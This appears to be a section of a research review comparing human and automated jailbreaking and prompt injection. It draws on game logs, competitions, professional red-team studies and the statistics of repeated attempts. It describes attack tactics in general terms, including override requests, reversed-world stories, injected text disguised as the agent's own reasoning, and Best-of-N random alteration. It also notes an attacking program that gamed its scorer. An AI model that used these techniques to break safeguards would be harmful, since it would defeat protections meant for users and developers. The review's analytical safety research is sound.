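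People also used the assistant in very different ways, which the average doesn't show. Nine of the 46 who had it asked it to write the whole jailbreak, and it refused, as the target would have. Others asked for a harmless-looking part of a prompt, or for a rewording, and got it. One participant passed the target's replies back to the assistant so it could adjust its next suggestion. The assistant was therefore most useful to people who already had some idea of what to ask for.

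### What experience changed

Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply making the forbidden request, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. The paper reports no significance test for this difference either, but one so large would occur by chance less than once in a million times. All these requests failed. Then 21 of the novices made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and failed again.

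This is the clearest effect of experience in the study. The experts knew how the system would respond to a direct request, so they skipped it. Skipping it isn't always wise, though, because a direct request takes one query and shows the tester whether the system refuses and, if so, what its refusals look like.

About nine in ten experts then imitated jailbreaks already in circulation, often using the same key phrases and the same names for fictional AI characters. The paper reports 41 people, or 95.3 per cent, but 41 of the 46 experts is 89.1 per cent. The reported percentage would fit 41 of 43, so three experts may be missing from the count, or someone may have made a mistake.

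Novices came up with some of the same general ideas without having seen them, but Yu and colleagues describe the novices' prompts as more varied. Some novices presented the request as a way of protecting people from harm, which the researchers hadn't found in the 448 jailbreaks they had collected online. Every participant who tried this approach got at least one detailed answer. The researchers suggest that novices' prompts varied more because they had fewer known examples in mind.

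These results suggest that experience reduces wasted attempts but may narrow the search. A person who has read the popular jailbreaks starts close to a working one and has little reason to try other approaches. The experts in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also concentrated on a small set of effective components.

Some of what the novices lacked could be put into words. The participants produced at least 766 failed prompts, an average of more than eight each. The researchers gave these to a program in which one model rewrote the prompt according to three general rules and another scored the target's reply. The rules came partly from an experiment in which the researchers removed components from a successful jailbreak. The program turned 729 of the 766 prompts into successes within 100 rounds each, and the 37 that still failed were short requests of one or two sentences. Few participants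 would have tried the same idea 100 times, however, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rules rather than from repeated attempts.

### How far the narrowing can be trusted

The way the researchers formed the groups may explain part of the result. Participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking, which many of them probably took to mean having read the well-known prompts. If so, the group who gave themselves a 6 or more would have included most of the people who had prompts to imitate. Yu and colleagues accept that self-ratings are subjective, but argue that the groups' different approaches and results show that the ratings measured something real. They probably did, but that may have been familiarity with published prompts, which a novice could acquire in an afternoon of reading. Collins would call that relational knowledge, and it is very different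 from the feel for a model's replies that practitioners describe.

The sample also contained few people who rated themselves 8 or above, and the researchers acknowledge that such people might behave differently. Some of the hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed had invented the prompts that others copied. Narrowing may therefore be typical of people with moderate experience, who know the standard methods but haven't had to develop new ones.

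The researchers judged the novices' prompts to be more varied after sorting them by hand, without a numerical measure. That judgment describes the novices as a group, and forty-six people who haven't read the same forums will produce a varied collection even if each of them has only one idea. The novices can be more varied as a group even if individual experts succeeded with several strategies, which is how the researchers interpret the experts' higher totals. A company that wants to find many weaknesses may therefore gain by adding a few novices to its team, while someone working alone would still be better off with an expert's range of strategies.

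Each attempt had to be a separate conversation, so nobody could use gradual escalation. Participants suggested this approach in a survey after the experiment, and the researchers then tried it. It failed halfway, when the requests became more openly harmful, but they describe their trial as limited. The separate conversations also gave experts no chance to show any skill at adjusting to replies as a conversation develops.

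The wording of the task may have mattered too. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that changing the instructions for automated attackers changed both the attacks they generated and the harms they uncovered. Those were simulations, but people may respond similarly. If the experts had been told to find something new rather than to get the most detailed answer, they might not have used the familiar prompts.

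The most serious limit is that familiar prompts still worked on GPT-3.5, so the experts lost nothing by imitating them. A narrow search does harm only when the answer lies outside it. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) shows how much difficulty can vary within one game. Players of Gandalf try to talk a chatbot into giving up a password, and between 1 October and 7 November 2024, 15,448 of them submitted 279,675 prompts. In the version with a general-purpose chatbot, 62.4 per cent of players beat a model whose system prompt had one sentence telling it to keep the password secret. Only 24.4 per cent got through all three stronger defences that followed, and 0.7 per cent beat the final level, which combined them. Players who lost interest count as failures, so these figures understate how many could have succeeded.

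The researchers randomly assigned the model, the type of application and the order of the three middle defences. They didn't assign training or select for expertise, so we can't tell from the game whether experienced players did better. But a task as hard as the final level would test narrowing much better than getting GPT-3.5 to write a fake news story, because most standard approaches would fail and people would have to find others.

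### Learning a system by using it

The novices and experts already differed before the experiment, so it doesn't show how anyone learns. To show that, an experiment has to vary what people can learn from. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, did this with a harmless task. They showed 1,893 people a picture and asked them to reproduce it by writing prompts for an image generator. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2 or the more capable DALL-E 3, and nobody knew which one they had. Participants had 25 minutes to make at least 10 attempts, and the best fifth earned a bonus.

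People with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24 per cent longer on average, and the gap grew over the ten attempts. Since the groups differed only by chance at the start, these people must have added the extra detail in response to the pictures they got, so they had learned something about a black-box system from its output alone.

The researchers reran prompts written for each model on the other to separate the effect of the better model from the effect of people adapting their prompts. Prompts written for DALL-E 2 did better on DALL-E 3, which accounted for 51 per cent of the newer model's advantage. Nearly all the rest came from people adapting their prompts. The total advantage was small, about 0.19 standard deviations. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 brought no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2, so what people had learned helped only with a model that could act on it. The same procedure could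 show how much of a jailbreak tester's success on a new system comes from old prompts and how much from new learning.

Strong and weak performers gained about equally from adapting (p = 0.24 for a difference), though the researchers say they could have missed a modest effect. They ranked people by their results in the task itself, so the result doesn't compare novices with experts. In a third group, GPT-4 silently rewrote each prompt before DALL-E 3 received it. This removed 58 per cent of the newer model's advantage, often because the rewriting added details that weren't in the picture.

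It is easier to learn to prompt an image generator than a chat system with safeguards. The participants could compare each image with the target and see what was wrong, such as a missing window or the wrong colour, while a refusal doesn't show what to change. The result shows that ordinary people can adapt to an unseen model by trial and error within half an hour when feedback is detailed. It is therefore plausible that jailbreakers learn in the same way from partial answers, but the result provides little evidence about learning from refusals.

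Neither experiment compared a group given written information about how the model works with a group not given it. That comparison would directly test whether technical knowledge can replace experience.

### Learning from attacks received

People also learn from examples, and logs from the game Tensor Trust recorded this on a large scale. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed the logs from June 2023 to February 2024 in *What Victims Take Away*. The study was observational, so its figures show which events tended to follow others but don't establish cause.

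Each player had a virtual bank account guarded by a language model, and wrote the instructions telling the model when to grant access. Other players tried to break in with prompt injections. An attack succeeded only if the model's whole reply was "access granted". The account's owner could then read the full attack, the reply and the result. The logs contain 563,349 attacks, including 415,644 on other players. Of the attacks on other players, 7.9 per cent succeeded.

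Chen and colleagues hypothesised that players would use attacks they had received more often than similar ones they hadn't, prefer those that had succeeded, and change their defences after a break-in. For each attack a player received, the researchers picked about five others that were circulating among similar accounts at the time but never reached that player. They then checked whether the player used each text against someone else within a week.

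| What the attack did to the player | Texts | Reused within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the defence | 13,839 | 10.0% |
| Made the model reveal the access code | 7,164 | 7.4% |
| Near-miss | 9,621 | 1.0% |
| Failed | 215,205 | 0.72% |
| Never reached the player (comparison texts) | 1,220,305 | 0.03% |

Successful attacks kept an advantage of 8.8 to 10.0 percentage points over the comparison texts in four versions of the analysis. They also beat failed attacks by 7.3 points (95 per cent interval 6.2 to 8.5) after adjusting for the text, the defence and the attacker. Friendship with the attacker doesn't seem to explain this, because players hardly ever used the same attacker's other texts. The logs don't show whether a player opened the record, but reuse was much more common among players who were active when the attack arrived.

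The near-misses, in which the reply began with "access granted" but continued, are relevant to intuition. The game scored them as failures because of the extra text, but a research assistant who didn't know the study's purpose judged that 98 per cent of a sample granted access at least partly. Although near-misses looked promising, players reused them no more than ordinary failures (a difference of −0.5 points, interval −1.6 to 0.7) and instead copied attempts that had succeeded.

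Players used closely related texts about as often after a near-miss as after a success. They may have seen the near-miss as a hint and improved on it, but a simpler explanation is that they copied a later success. In 58 per cent of near-misses, the same attacker broke in within the next hour, nearly always with a different text. A player who copied that text would count as using a related one if the wording was similar. When the researchers counted only new variants that the player was the first to use, the effect of a near-miss fell to 1.0 point, which is within the range of chance.

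Owners returned within a week after only 27 per cent of the 12,531 break-ins. In 78 per cent of those cases they put a changed defence into service within the week, and in 45 per cent they used the attack or a close copy of it against somebody else. After a repair, the success rate of similar attacks fell by 24.5 percentage points more against that owner than against other players over the same period (interval 13.3 to 36.2). This estimate uses only the 203 break-ins with enough attacks before and after the repair.

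Repairs helped more when the next attack was more similar to the earlier one. The relative fall was 47.4 points for exactly the same text and 16.5 points under the loosest definition of a similar text. These estimates use different sets of break-ins and have wide margins of error, but their order suggests that players mostly learned to stop the attack they had seen and were less well protected against variations on it.

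Learning by example rarely turned newcomers into attackers. Of 3,244 players who attacked others, only six used a text they had received for their first attack. Reuse was concentrated among players who had attacked heavily in the previous week, and total experience made little difference once the researchers accounted for recent activity. This doesn't show that active players learned better, because someone who attacks often has more opportunities to reuse a text.

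Copied texts, meaning those that the player had received before first using them, worked in 16.4 per cent of attacks, against 4.1 per cent for original texts, which the player was the first to submit. Attacks with copied texts made up 8.9 per cent of the attacks in this part of the analysis but 23.2 per cent of the successful ones. The comparison is biased towards copying, because players mostly copied texts that had already worked, while the original texts include half-formed ideas. Original texts still accounted for 48.1 per cent of the successes.

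*Tensor Trust* (2023), the paper that introduced the game, describes successful strategies spreading in waves until most active accounts could resist them. A player who only imitates, as most of the experts in the fake-news experiment did, will waste few attempts while a wave lasts but will depend on other people to find the next strategy by trial and error.

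## People against automated search in competitions and platform logs

A program can also work by trial and error, and can send prompts much faster than a person can type them. Three large comparisons seem to disagree about which does better. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that professional testers beat six automated attacks on every defence they tried. For *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) studied the logs of a public puzzle site and found that users who automated their attacks solved more puzzles than users who worked by hand. For *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people together beat every challenge, while an automated search beat 69 per cent of those it tried.

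The targets in the competition were AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email and a calendar. Contestants wrote text for the agent to come across in its work, for instance in a calendar entry, and tried to make it carry out a task its user hadn't asked for. This is indirect prompt injection. It differs from jailbreaking because the text reaches the model as material to read, not as a request from the user. The three studies also differ in most other respects:

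| | Mulla and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 30 puzzles, mostly extracting a secret | 240 harmful requests | 40 prompt-injection challenges |
| People | 1,674 users of a public site | Experienced professional testers | Over 500 contestants, $20,000 in prizes |
| Limits on people | Own choice; one user made 37,698 attempts | 30 minutes per tester, no query limit | Repeated tries; long texts scored less |
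| Programs | Whatever users wrote | Six published attacks, one message each | One search, up to 800 queries per scenario |
| Feedback to people | The reply, including any secret | The reply | The agent's reasoning and tool calls, and pass or fail |
| Success | The site verifies the secret | Reviewer and GPT-4o accept a full answer | The agent carries out the attacker's task |

### The puzzle site

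The puzzle site, Crucible, belongs to Dreadnode, the company where Mulla and colleagues work. In a typical puzzle, a chatbot's system prompt contains a secret text, called a flag, and tells the chatbot not to reveal it. Some harder puzzles connect the model to a database or a command line. Users can type into a chat window or send prompts from a program, and the site supplies sample code. The logs cover 400 days up to 21 March 2025 and contain 214,271 attempts. Most puzzles ran on models such as GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, so the absolute solve rates are out of date.

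Only 1.97 per cent of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8 per cent of the puzzles they tried. Mulla and colleagues treat one user's whole effort on one puzzle as a single case. Only 3–5 per cent of users automated anything, but users solved 69.5 per cent of the 347 cases that involved automation, against 47.6 per cent of the manual cases. They solved 76.9 per cent of the 160 cases in which they relied entirely on programs, and 63.1 per cent of the 187 in which they mixed programs with typing.

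People chose whether to automate, so the automated and manual groups differed before anyone sent a prompt. Someone who writes a program for a puzzle knows how to code and cares enough to spend time on it. The manual group contains nearly all the casual visitors. The median user made 18 attempts across all puzzles, and 41.1 per cent of users never solved any.

The researchers' method of identifying automation adds to this bias. They split the logs into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. Their initial rules labelled a session of ten attempts or fewer as manual, and one with more than 1,000 attempts, or more than 40 in a minute, as automated. They then trained a classifier, which relied most on the number of attempts, and had language models judge the sessions it picked out. A visitor who gave up after five tries therefore counts as a manual failure, while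 a very persistent user is more likely to count as automated. Part of the 22-point gap is probably due to differences in persistence.

Self-selection could also hide some of the benefit of automation. A user who solves a puzzle by hand in two minutes has no reason to write a program, but one who fails by hand may turn to a program and end up in the mixed group. This may be why mixed cases did worse than fully automated ones. Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human ideas with automated testing. That is sensible, but their logs can't show that the combination works best.

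The choice of puzzles explains much less of the gap. Mulla and colleagues warn that people are more likely to automate hard puzzles. But if the manual users had spread their efforts over the 30 puzzles in the same proportions as the automated users, their solve rate would have been about 48 per cent, almost exactly their actual rate.

Automation had the higher solve rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles. On one puzzle with about 39 automated cases, the solve rate was 95 per cent with automation and 84 per cent by hand. On another with about 34, the rates were 72 and 52 per cent. People did better on the other five puzzles, but none of those had more than about 17 automated cases, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The five have no obvious feature in common. One involved a database, and two involved extracting a secret despite a limit on reply length.

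The median successful solution took 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. Mulla and colleagues describe manual solving as 5.2 times faster, although their two medians give a ratio of 7.7. They suggest that intuition lets people leap to a promising idea. They also suggest, and this is probably the main reason, that people don't usually write a program for a puzzle they can solve quickly by hand.

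The times for particular puzzles don't fit the intuition theory well. On a puzzle that the researchers class as systematic exploration, where programs should have the advantage, people took 3.9 minutes and programs took 25.8. The paper reports that programs were faster on a database puzzle called popcorn (82 minutes against 167 for people), but its results table lists no manual solution of popcorn.

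### Professional testers in conversation

Li and colleagues tested four defences for the company Scale AI. Each defence was a modified version of the same small open model, Llama 3 8B, with no separate filters. Most of the testers had examined at least three leading language models before their release. The testers had ordinary black-box access through a chat interface, but they could also choose among three settings for the randomness of replies.

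A tester had 30 minutes for each request. If the tester got only a partial answer, a second tester started over without seeing the earlier attempt. A third tester could try if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. The table shows each method's success rate on the 240 requests.

| Defence | People | Best single program | Any of the six programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
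| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0%* | 0%* |

\* From the developers' own earlier tests, which covered only some of the six attacks.

The results for CYGNET aren't directly comparable, because the developers may have used a different system prompt. On the other three defences, people beat all six programs combined by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. Two of the programs did much worse than the testers even though they could use the model's weights, which the testers couldn't see. The human successes also had to pass a stricter check, since a reviewer had to approve each one before GPT-4o judged it.

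But the programs sent only one message per conversation, while 91.6 per cent of the human successes took more than one turn. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the gap came from human judgement and how much from the extra turns. Li and colleagues say their results don't prove human testing superior. They also note that it costs far more, and that the programs ran at default settings.

The testers' comments describe how they used the extra turns. RR tended to produce gibberish when certain words appeared. One tester used harmless questions to find out which words triggered this, then started a new conversation and avoided them. This was a controlled experiment, and the tester could have written down the procedure for a beginner. Another tester had often beaten CYGNET with a tactic based on reversing meanings, but found that it almost never worked on LAT and had to look for another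 tactic.

A colleague, however, reported a lot of success on LAT with stories set in a world where everything is reversed. The two tactics may affect the model differently, or one of the testers may have generalised from a few lucky or unlucky attempts, but their comments don't show which.

In a separate experiment, the testers tried to recover technical biology information that developers had tried to remove from a model. They lacked knowledge of the subject and found 30 minutes too short, so Li and colleagues removed the time limit and ended the experiment after 240 hours of work in total. The testers still beat the six programs combined by 25.6 points, but they succeeded less often than in the main experiment. Li and colleagues suspect that such targets require subject expertise, which skill with prompts can't replace.

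### The prize competition

Nasr and colleagues gave people and a program the same kind of task, with a clear result after each attempt. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, so they saw more than strict black-box access allows. They could tell, for instance, whether the reasoning mentioned their text and why the agent didn't act on it. But they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

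The automated search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write new attacks in a loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating. The competition and the search had 29 scenarios in common. Each scenario had at least one contestant who succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69 per cent of them. The search had trouble mainly with GPT-5 Mini, the more resistant model. In a larger set of tests, it succeeded on 47 to 81 per cent of scenarios against GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defence, compared with 71 to 100 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

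The comparison favours the contestants because it pools their results. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario independently, and the scenario counted as solved if any one of them succeeded, but the search ran only once. Nasr and colleagues point out that the search's results vary a lot between runs, so several runs would probably have solved more scenarios.

They also describe the contestants as more efficient with queries, since the best needed as few as 50. But the query budget seems to apply to each contestant separately, so 200 people with 50 queries each can send 10,000 in total, far more than the search's 800.

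Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75 per cent and the search on 69 per cent, ahead of the other two contestants. The gap between the best contestant and the search is about two scenarios, which is too small to show that the contestant was better. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others, whereas the search followed the same procedure throughout.

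### Averages and crowds

Whether people beat automated search depends on which people are counted. In the competition, the best contestant did about as well as the search, and all the contestants together did much better. The average contestant would have looked much worse, because fewer than 10 per cent of submissions worked for most combinations of model and defence, and for a few the rate rounded to zero.

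The averages can also give strange results. Nasr and colleagues ran one challenge with and without PromptGuard, a filter meant to detect prompt injections. For five of the six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter on. A filter is unlikely to help an attacker, so probably either different people attempted the two versions or participants had more practice by the time they reached the filtered one.

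HackAPrompt's first competition, which Schulhoff and colleagues describe, drew more than 2,800 participants in 2023 and collected over 600,000 prompts. Contestants could experiment in a practice area before entering prompts for a score. In the practice area, 7.7 per cent of prompts worked, compared with 83.2 per cent of those entered for a score. Contestants naturally entered prompts that had already worked, so the difference doesn't mean that there was a large group of beginners and a small group of experts. The practice prompts were anonymous, so nobody can tell how many failures each successful contestant had.

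Some of the best teams in that competition also automated part of their work, building tools to share prompts, test them in large numbers and shorten them. Contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days, but nobody ever solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis. The quick solutions are evidence of what a crowd can find, but they don't measure what a typical contestant could do alone.

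In Tensor Trust, copied texts worked more often than original ones, so a player's success rate depended partly on whose attacks they had seen. Effort was very uneven on Crucible, where one user made nearly 18 per cent of all attempts. Results in these collections are concentrated among relatively few people and prompts, but the data can't be used to separate the effect of skill from the effects of practice, copying and persistence.

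### When a program has the advantage

Crucible's puzzles suit programs because a program can easily check whether a reply contains the secret and, if it doesn't, try another prompt. Sending many prompts can then make up for choosing them poorly. On the hardest puzzle, 0.03 per cent of attempts worked, or about one in 3,300. At one prompt a minute, a person with that success rate would need about 55 hours to succeed once. One logged program solved popcorn on its 614th attempt, after trying variations that few people would have had the patience to type.

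When an attack seeks a harmful answer, there is no secret to check for in the reply, so an automated attack needs a judge to decide whether it succeeded. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o, acting as the judge, often counted incomplete or irrelevant answers as successes. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking program learned to raise its score by repeating a piece of text many times, which exploited the scoring method but didn't reveal a real weakness in the defence. A person who reads the replies can notice these errors and try a different approach.

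Conversations are even harder for a program to search because they branch at every reply. A person can read a partial answer, guess what is keeping the model from answering fully and choose a follow-up. Intuition may help most here. That would also explain why people did better than programs in Li and colleagues' experiment, though nobody has tested the idea by giving people and programs the same conversations and varying only how clear the feedback is.

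On a difficult target, a program needs a good measure of progress as well as a clear result for each attempt. Each attempt in the prize competition had a definite result, but the search still failed on 31 per cent of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues explain that pass or fail alone doesn't show whether a search is getting closer, so they added a second model that rated each attempt from 1 to 10. A program can do without such ratings if it succeeds often enough by chance. People may be better at judging progress, although the players in Tensor Trust made little use of near-misses.

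Nasr and colleagues compare this with the history of attacks on image classifiers. Simple algorithms easily beat people at attacking images because the algorithms could calculate which small changes would mislead the classifier. Text is harder to search because a prompt can't change by tiny amounts, and changing one word may have an unpredictable effect. In most other areas of computer security, people still find the new attacks. The exceptions are problems that reduce to a simple search, such as guessing passwords, and many of Crucible's puzzles are like this.

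### Stronger attackers in 2026

The programs in these studies relied on models from 2025 or earlier, and later models have done much better. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a model of that name, which OpenAI trained specifically to attack other models. They took scenarios from a prompt-injection competition held in late 2025, removed the human-written attacks and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human average with a single attack and no access to the target. It did better when it could query the target and revise its attack, and GPT-Red did much better than GPT-5.5 or the people.

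GPT-5.5's result without access is the most relevant to intuition. The model had no replies to learn from, so its knowledge of what might work must have come from its training, which presumably included published attacks and discussions of them. If so, much of what an average contestant knows is already available in writing. The result doesn't show whether this is also true of the best contestants, because the comparison uses an average.

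GPT-Red also had advantages that an outside tester wouldn't have. It began as a copy of GPT-5.5, practised on earlier OpenAI models and often had access to the probabilities behind their replies during training. This training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the corresponding stage of its recent main models. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and Wallace and colleagues add that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may find kinds of attack that it hasn't.

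Other reports support the same conclusion, but their comparisons are weaker. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) presents an attack program called PIMiner, which succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28.6 per cent of cases with one attempt and 42.9 per cent with ten. It compares the first figure with an average of 1.0 per cent for people in a different study. Averages like that include many inexperienced contestants, as the other competitions showed, so the gap doesn't show that PIMiner outperforms experts. PIMiner was also much less successful against Claude Opus 4.5.

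Programs still have an advantage over people on puzzles. According to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), leading models solved up to 61 per cent of the 70 black-box challenges in AIRTBench, a 2025 benchmark, and were over 5,000 times as efficient as people on difficult ones.

Some evidence suggests that programs can now find new kinds of attack as well as vary old ones. Nasr and colleagues saw nothing completely new in the attacks their search produced in 2025. But Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red independently discovered an attack in which the injected text is disguised as the target's own reasoning, and another research group found it at about the same time. Early in training, GPT-Red used crude commands to ignore earlier instructions, much like those the novices tried in the fake-news experiment. It developed more elaborate attacks as its targets learned to resist.

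Early versions of GPT-Red often settled on a narrow set of attacks when OpenAI trained them against a single target, much as the experienced participants' search narrowed in that experiment. Training against many different targets produced more variety, because no single approach worked on all of them. Human testers might also benefit from practicing on many different targets.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first tested its attacks on a simulation, as some early hobbyists had done with homemade system prompts. It then achieved all three goals on the real machine, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. But people had chosen the target, described the system and set the goals, so GPT-Red only had to find a message that worked.

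These newer comparisons with people concern prompt injection and puzzles, where success is relatively easy to check. They don't repeat Li and colleagues' test, in which professionals had to get complete answers to harmful requests through conversation. GPT-Red did train on multi-turn jailbreaks, so it doesn't have the main limitation of the 2024 programs. OpenAI also replayed the human attacks from the 2025 competition against GPT-5.6 and found that none truly worked, but those attacks were static and written for older models.

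## How many queries a search needs

A hobbyist typing prompts and a program sending thousands of them go through the same cycle, which Nasr and colleagues divide into four steps. The searcher proposes an input, scores the response, selects the attempts worth keeping, and uses them to update how it produces the next input.

In one prize competition, contestants proposed texts and the site scored each one as a pass or a fail. Contestants often submitted several, selected one that had worked and updated it by cutting words to earn more points. Manual work without points or prizes follows a similar process. One participant in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* listed the faults in each output and traced them back to his instructions, which amounts to scoring and updating.

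People and programs carry out the steps differently. Some programs calculate the next proposal from the target model's weights, which requires white-box access. GPT-Red's training updated the attacking model. A person updates a mental model, often without writing anything down. Intuition may be a sense of what to propose, or a feeling that a failed attempt deserves another look. A search that uses neither intuition nor learning is a baseline for judging how much each one helps.

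### Trying again without learning anything

Suppose a searcher keeps making attempts at one forbidden request, each with the same chance p of success. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all N of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so

P(at least one success in N tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Chance per try | Tries for a 50 per cent chance of success | Tries for a 95 per cent chance |
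|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

A hobbyist who makes 240 queries in an afternoon will succeed 91 per cent of the time if p, the chance that a single query works, is 1 per cent, but only 21 per cent of the time if p is 0.1 per cent. So the professional who couldn't remember his team ever failing may have been very skilled, or may just have been patient enough to break the models of early 2023.

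By the same formula, intuition or technical knowledge that raises p from 0.1 to 1 per cent cuts the number of queries needed by about 90 per cent. A program that can make ten times as many queries gets the same result without either.

Real attempts are rarely independent, though. Suppose each idea has a one in ten chance of working against a particular system, and an idea that works succeeds on half its tries. A searcher who uses 100 queries on a single idea succeeds 10 per cent of the time, because repeating an idea that doesn't work never helps. Trying ten ideas ten times each succeeds 65 per cent of the time. The number of queries is the same, so the whole gain comes from variety, which the experienced participants in the fake-news experiment tended to give up.

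*AI Security Leaderboard* accounts for overlap between jailbreaks when it estimates what one costs to find. If ten working jailbreaks are minor variations on one technique, it counts them as little more than one discovery. It measures the overlap by how many components the jailbreaks share.

### Why the average misleads

Requests also differ in difficulty. If half the requests in a set have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.001, the mean is about 0.05. If every request had that mean probability, 100 tries per request would succeed on more than 99 per cent of them. The actual figure is about 55 per cent, because 100 tries succeed on nearly all the easy requests but only 9.5 per cent of the hard ones. Succeeding on 95 per cent of the whole set takes about 2,300 tries per request, compared with 58 when calculated from the mean.

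The same example shows how the success rate per attempt can be a misleading measure of a tester's improvement. If she doubles her chance on the easy half of the requests, from 0.1 to 0.2, the rate nearly doubles, but after 100 tries at each request she has still succeeded on only 55 per cent of them. If she instead raises her chance on the hard half from 0.001 to 0.01, the rate rises only from 5.05 to 5.5 per cent, but she succeeds on 82 per cent of the requests after 100 tries.

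Difficulty varies this much for cleverer searches too. Against GPT-5 Mini without an added defence, the automated search that Nasr and colleagues ran succeeded on 75 per cent of scenarios, and half of those successes came within 58 queries. The search failed on the other quarter despite a budget of 800 queries. If every scenario had been equally hard and every query an independent try, it would have failed on fewer than one in 10,000. Either some scenarios must have been much harder than others, or the search got stuck on some of them. Nasr and colleagues report that it usually made little progress after the first 100 to 200 queries, and they suspect that running more searches in parallel would help more than running longer ones. That fits the hobbyist's description of local maxima and the need to start again somewhere else.

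### A long tail of hard requests

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested how well repeated attempts worked against the models of that time. A program made small random alterations to a request, sent each version, and stopped when a judge flagged a reply as harmful or the queries ran out. The attack success rate was the share of 159 requests, taken from a standard test set, for which at least one attempt worked. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate was 0.6 per cent with one unaltered attempt per request, 41 per cent with 100 altered versions, and 78 per cent with 10,000.

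In text, sending 500 altered versions of a request succeeded on at least 3.5 times as many requests as sending the plain wording 500 times. When the researchers sent a successful version again, it worked only about 20 per cent of the time.

A hundred times as many tries didn't even double the success rate. If all the requests had been equally hard, a rate of 41 per cent after 100 tries would have meant more than 99 per cent after 1,000. Hughes and colleagues found that the results followed a power law instead:

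−log(ASR) ≈ a × N^(−b),

where ASR is the attack success rate after N tries and a and b are constants for each model. Once most requests have given way, −log(ASR) is close to the share that haven't. Under a power law, that share shrinks by a fixed factor each time the searcher multiplies the number of tries by ten. For a single request, by contrast, the chance of having failed so far shrinks by a fixed factor with every try, which is much faster.

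In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and confirmed that each request, taken alone, followed 1 − (1 − p)^N. The power law appears only in the average over requests, and it comes from the spread of p across them.

After N tries, most requests with p well above 1/N have succeeded and most with p well below 1/N haven't, so the share yet to succeed is roughly the share with p below 1/N. This share can be calculated exactly if p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The average chance of failing N times is then 1/(N + 1), so 10 per cent of requests remain after 9 tries and 1 per cent after 99. This is a power law with b = 1.

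Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). When b is below 1, requests cluster near zero. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply a b of about 0.28, which means that more than half of the requests with p below one in 1,000 also have p below one in 10,000. Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law, but its results also support the explanation. Every request succeeded within the budget, so requests did not cluster near zero, and the success rate rose faster than any power law.

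Hughes and colleagues fitted such a curve to the first 1,000 tries and used it to predict the text results after 10,000. Their average error was 4.4 percentage points, although they underestimated the weaker models' results. If the Claude 3.5 Sonnet curve continued unchanged, reaching a 95 per cent success rate would take about 3 million tries per request.

Nobody knows whether the pattern would continue. Hughes and colleagues suggest that repetition may eventually succeed on any request, but a request that has resisted 10,000 tries could have a 0.03 per cent chance of success per try or no chance at all, and the results would look the same. If some requests can never succeed, the curve flattens out below 100 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the pattern may appear because people who build test sets choose problems of varied difficulty, and because researchers pay more attention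 to tidy curves. A company's real list of forbidden requests may not have the same spread of difficulty.

### What a reply is worth

Plain repetition ignores everything in a reply except whether it counts as a success, and information theory can show how little that is. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer is much likelier, the average information is smaller:

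H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q),

where q is the chance of a yes. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit at q = 0.5. When success has a 1 per cent chance, a yes-or-no reply carries about 0.08 bits, and at 0.1 per cent it carries about 0.01. A searcher who expects a refusal and gets one has learned almost nothing.

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 approaches works. Identifying it takes about 10 bits of information, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves about one. A searcher whose queries each ruled out half of the remaining approaches would need ten queries. Trying the approaches one at a time takes about 500 queries on average.

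Professional testers sometimes do something like the halving. One tester in Li and colleagues' experiment used harmless questions to find which words made a defended model produce gibberish. The two possible results of such a question may be about equally likely, so it can provide up to 1 bit of information, about 12 times as much as an attempt to get the forbidden answer that is unlikely to succeed. The tester may have thought of this as common sense, but it is also a mathematically sound way to search.

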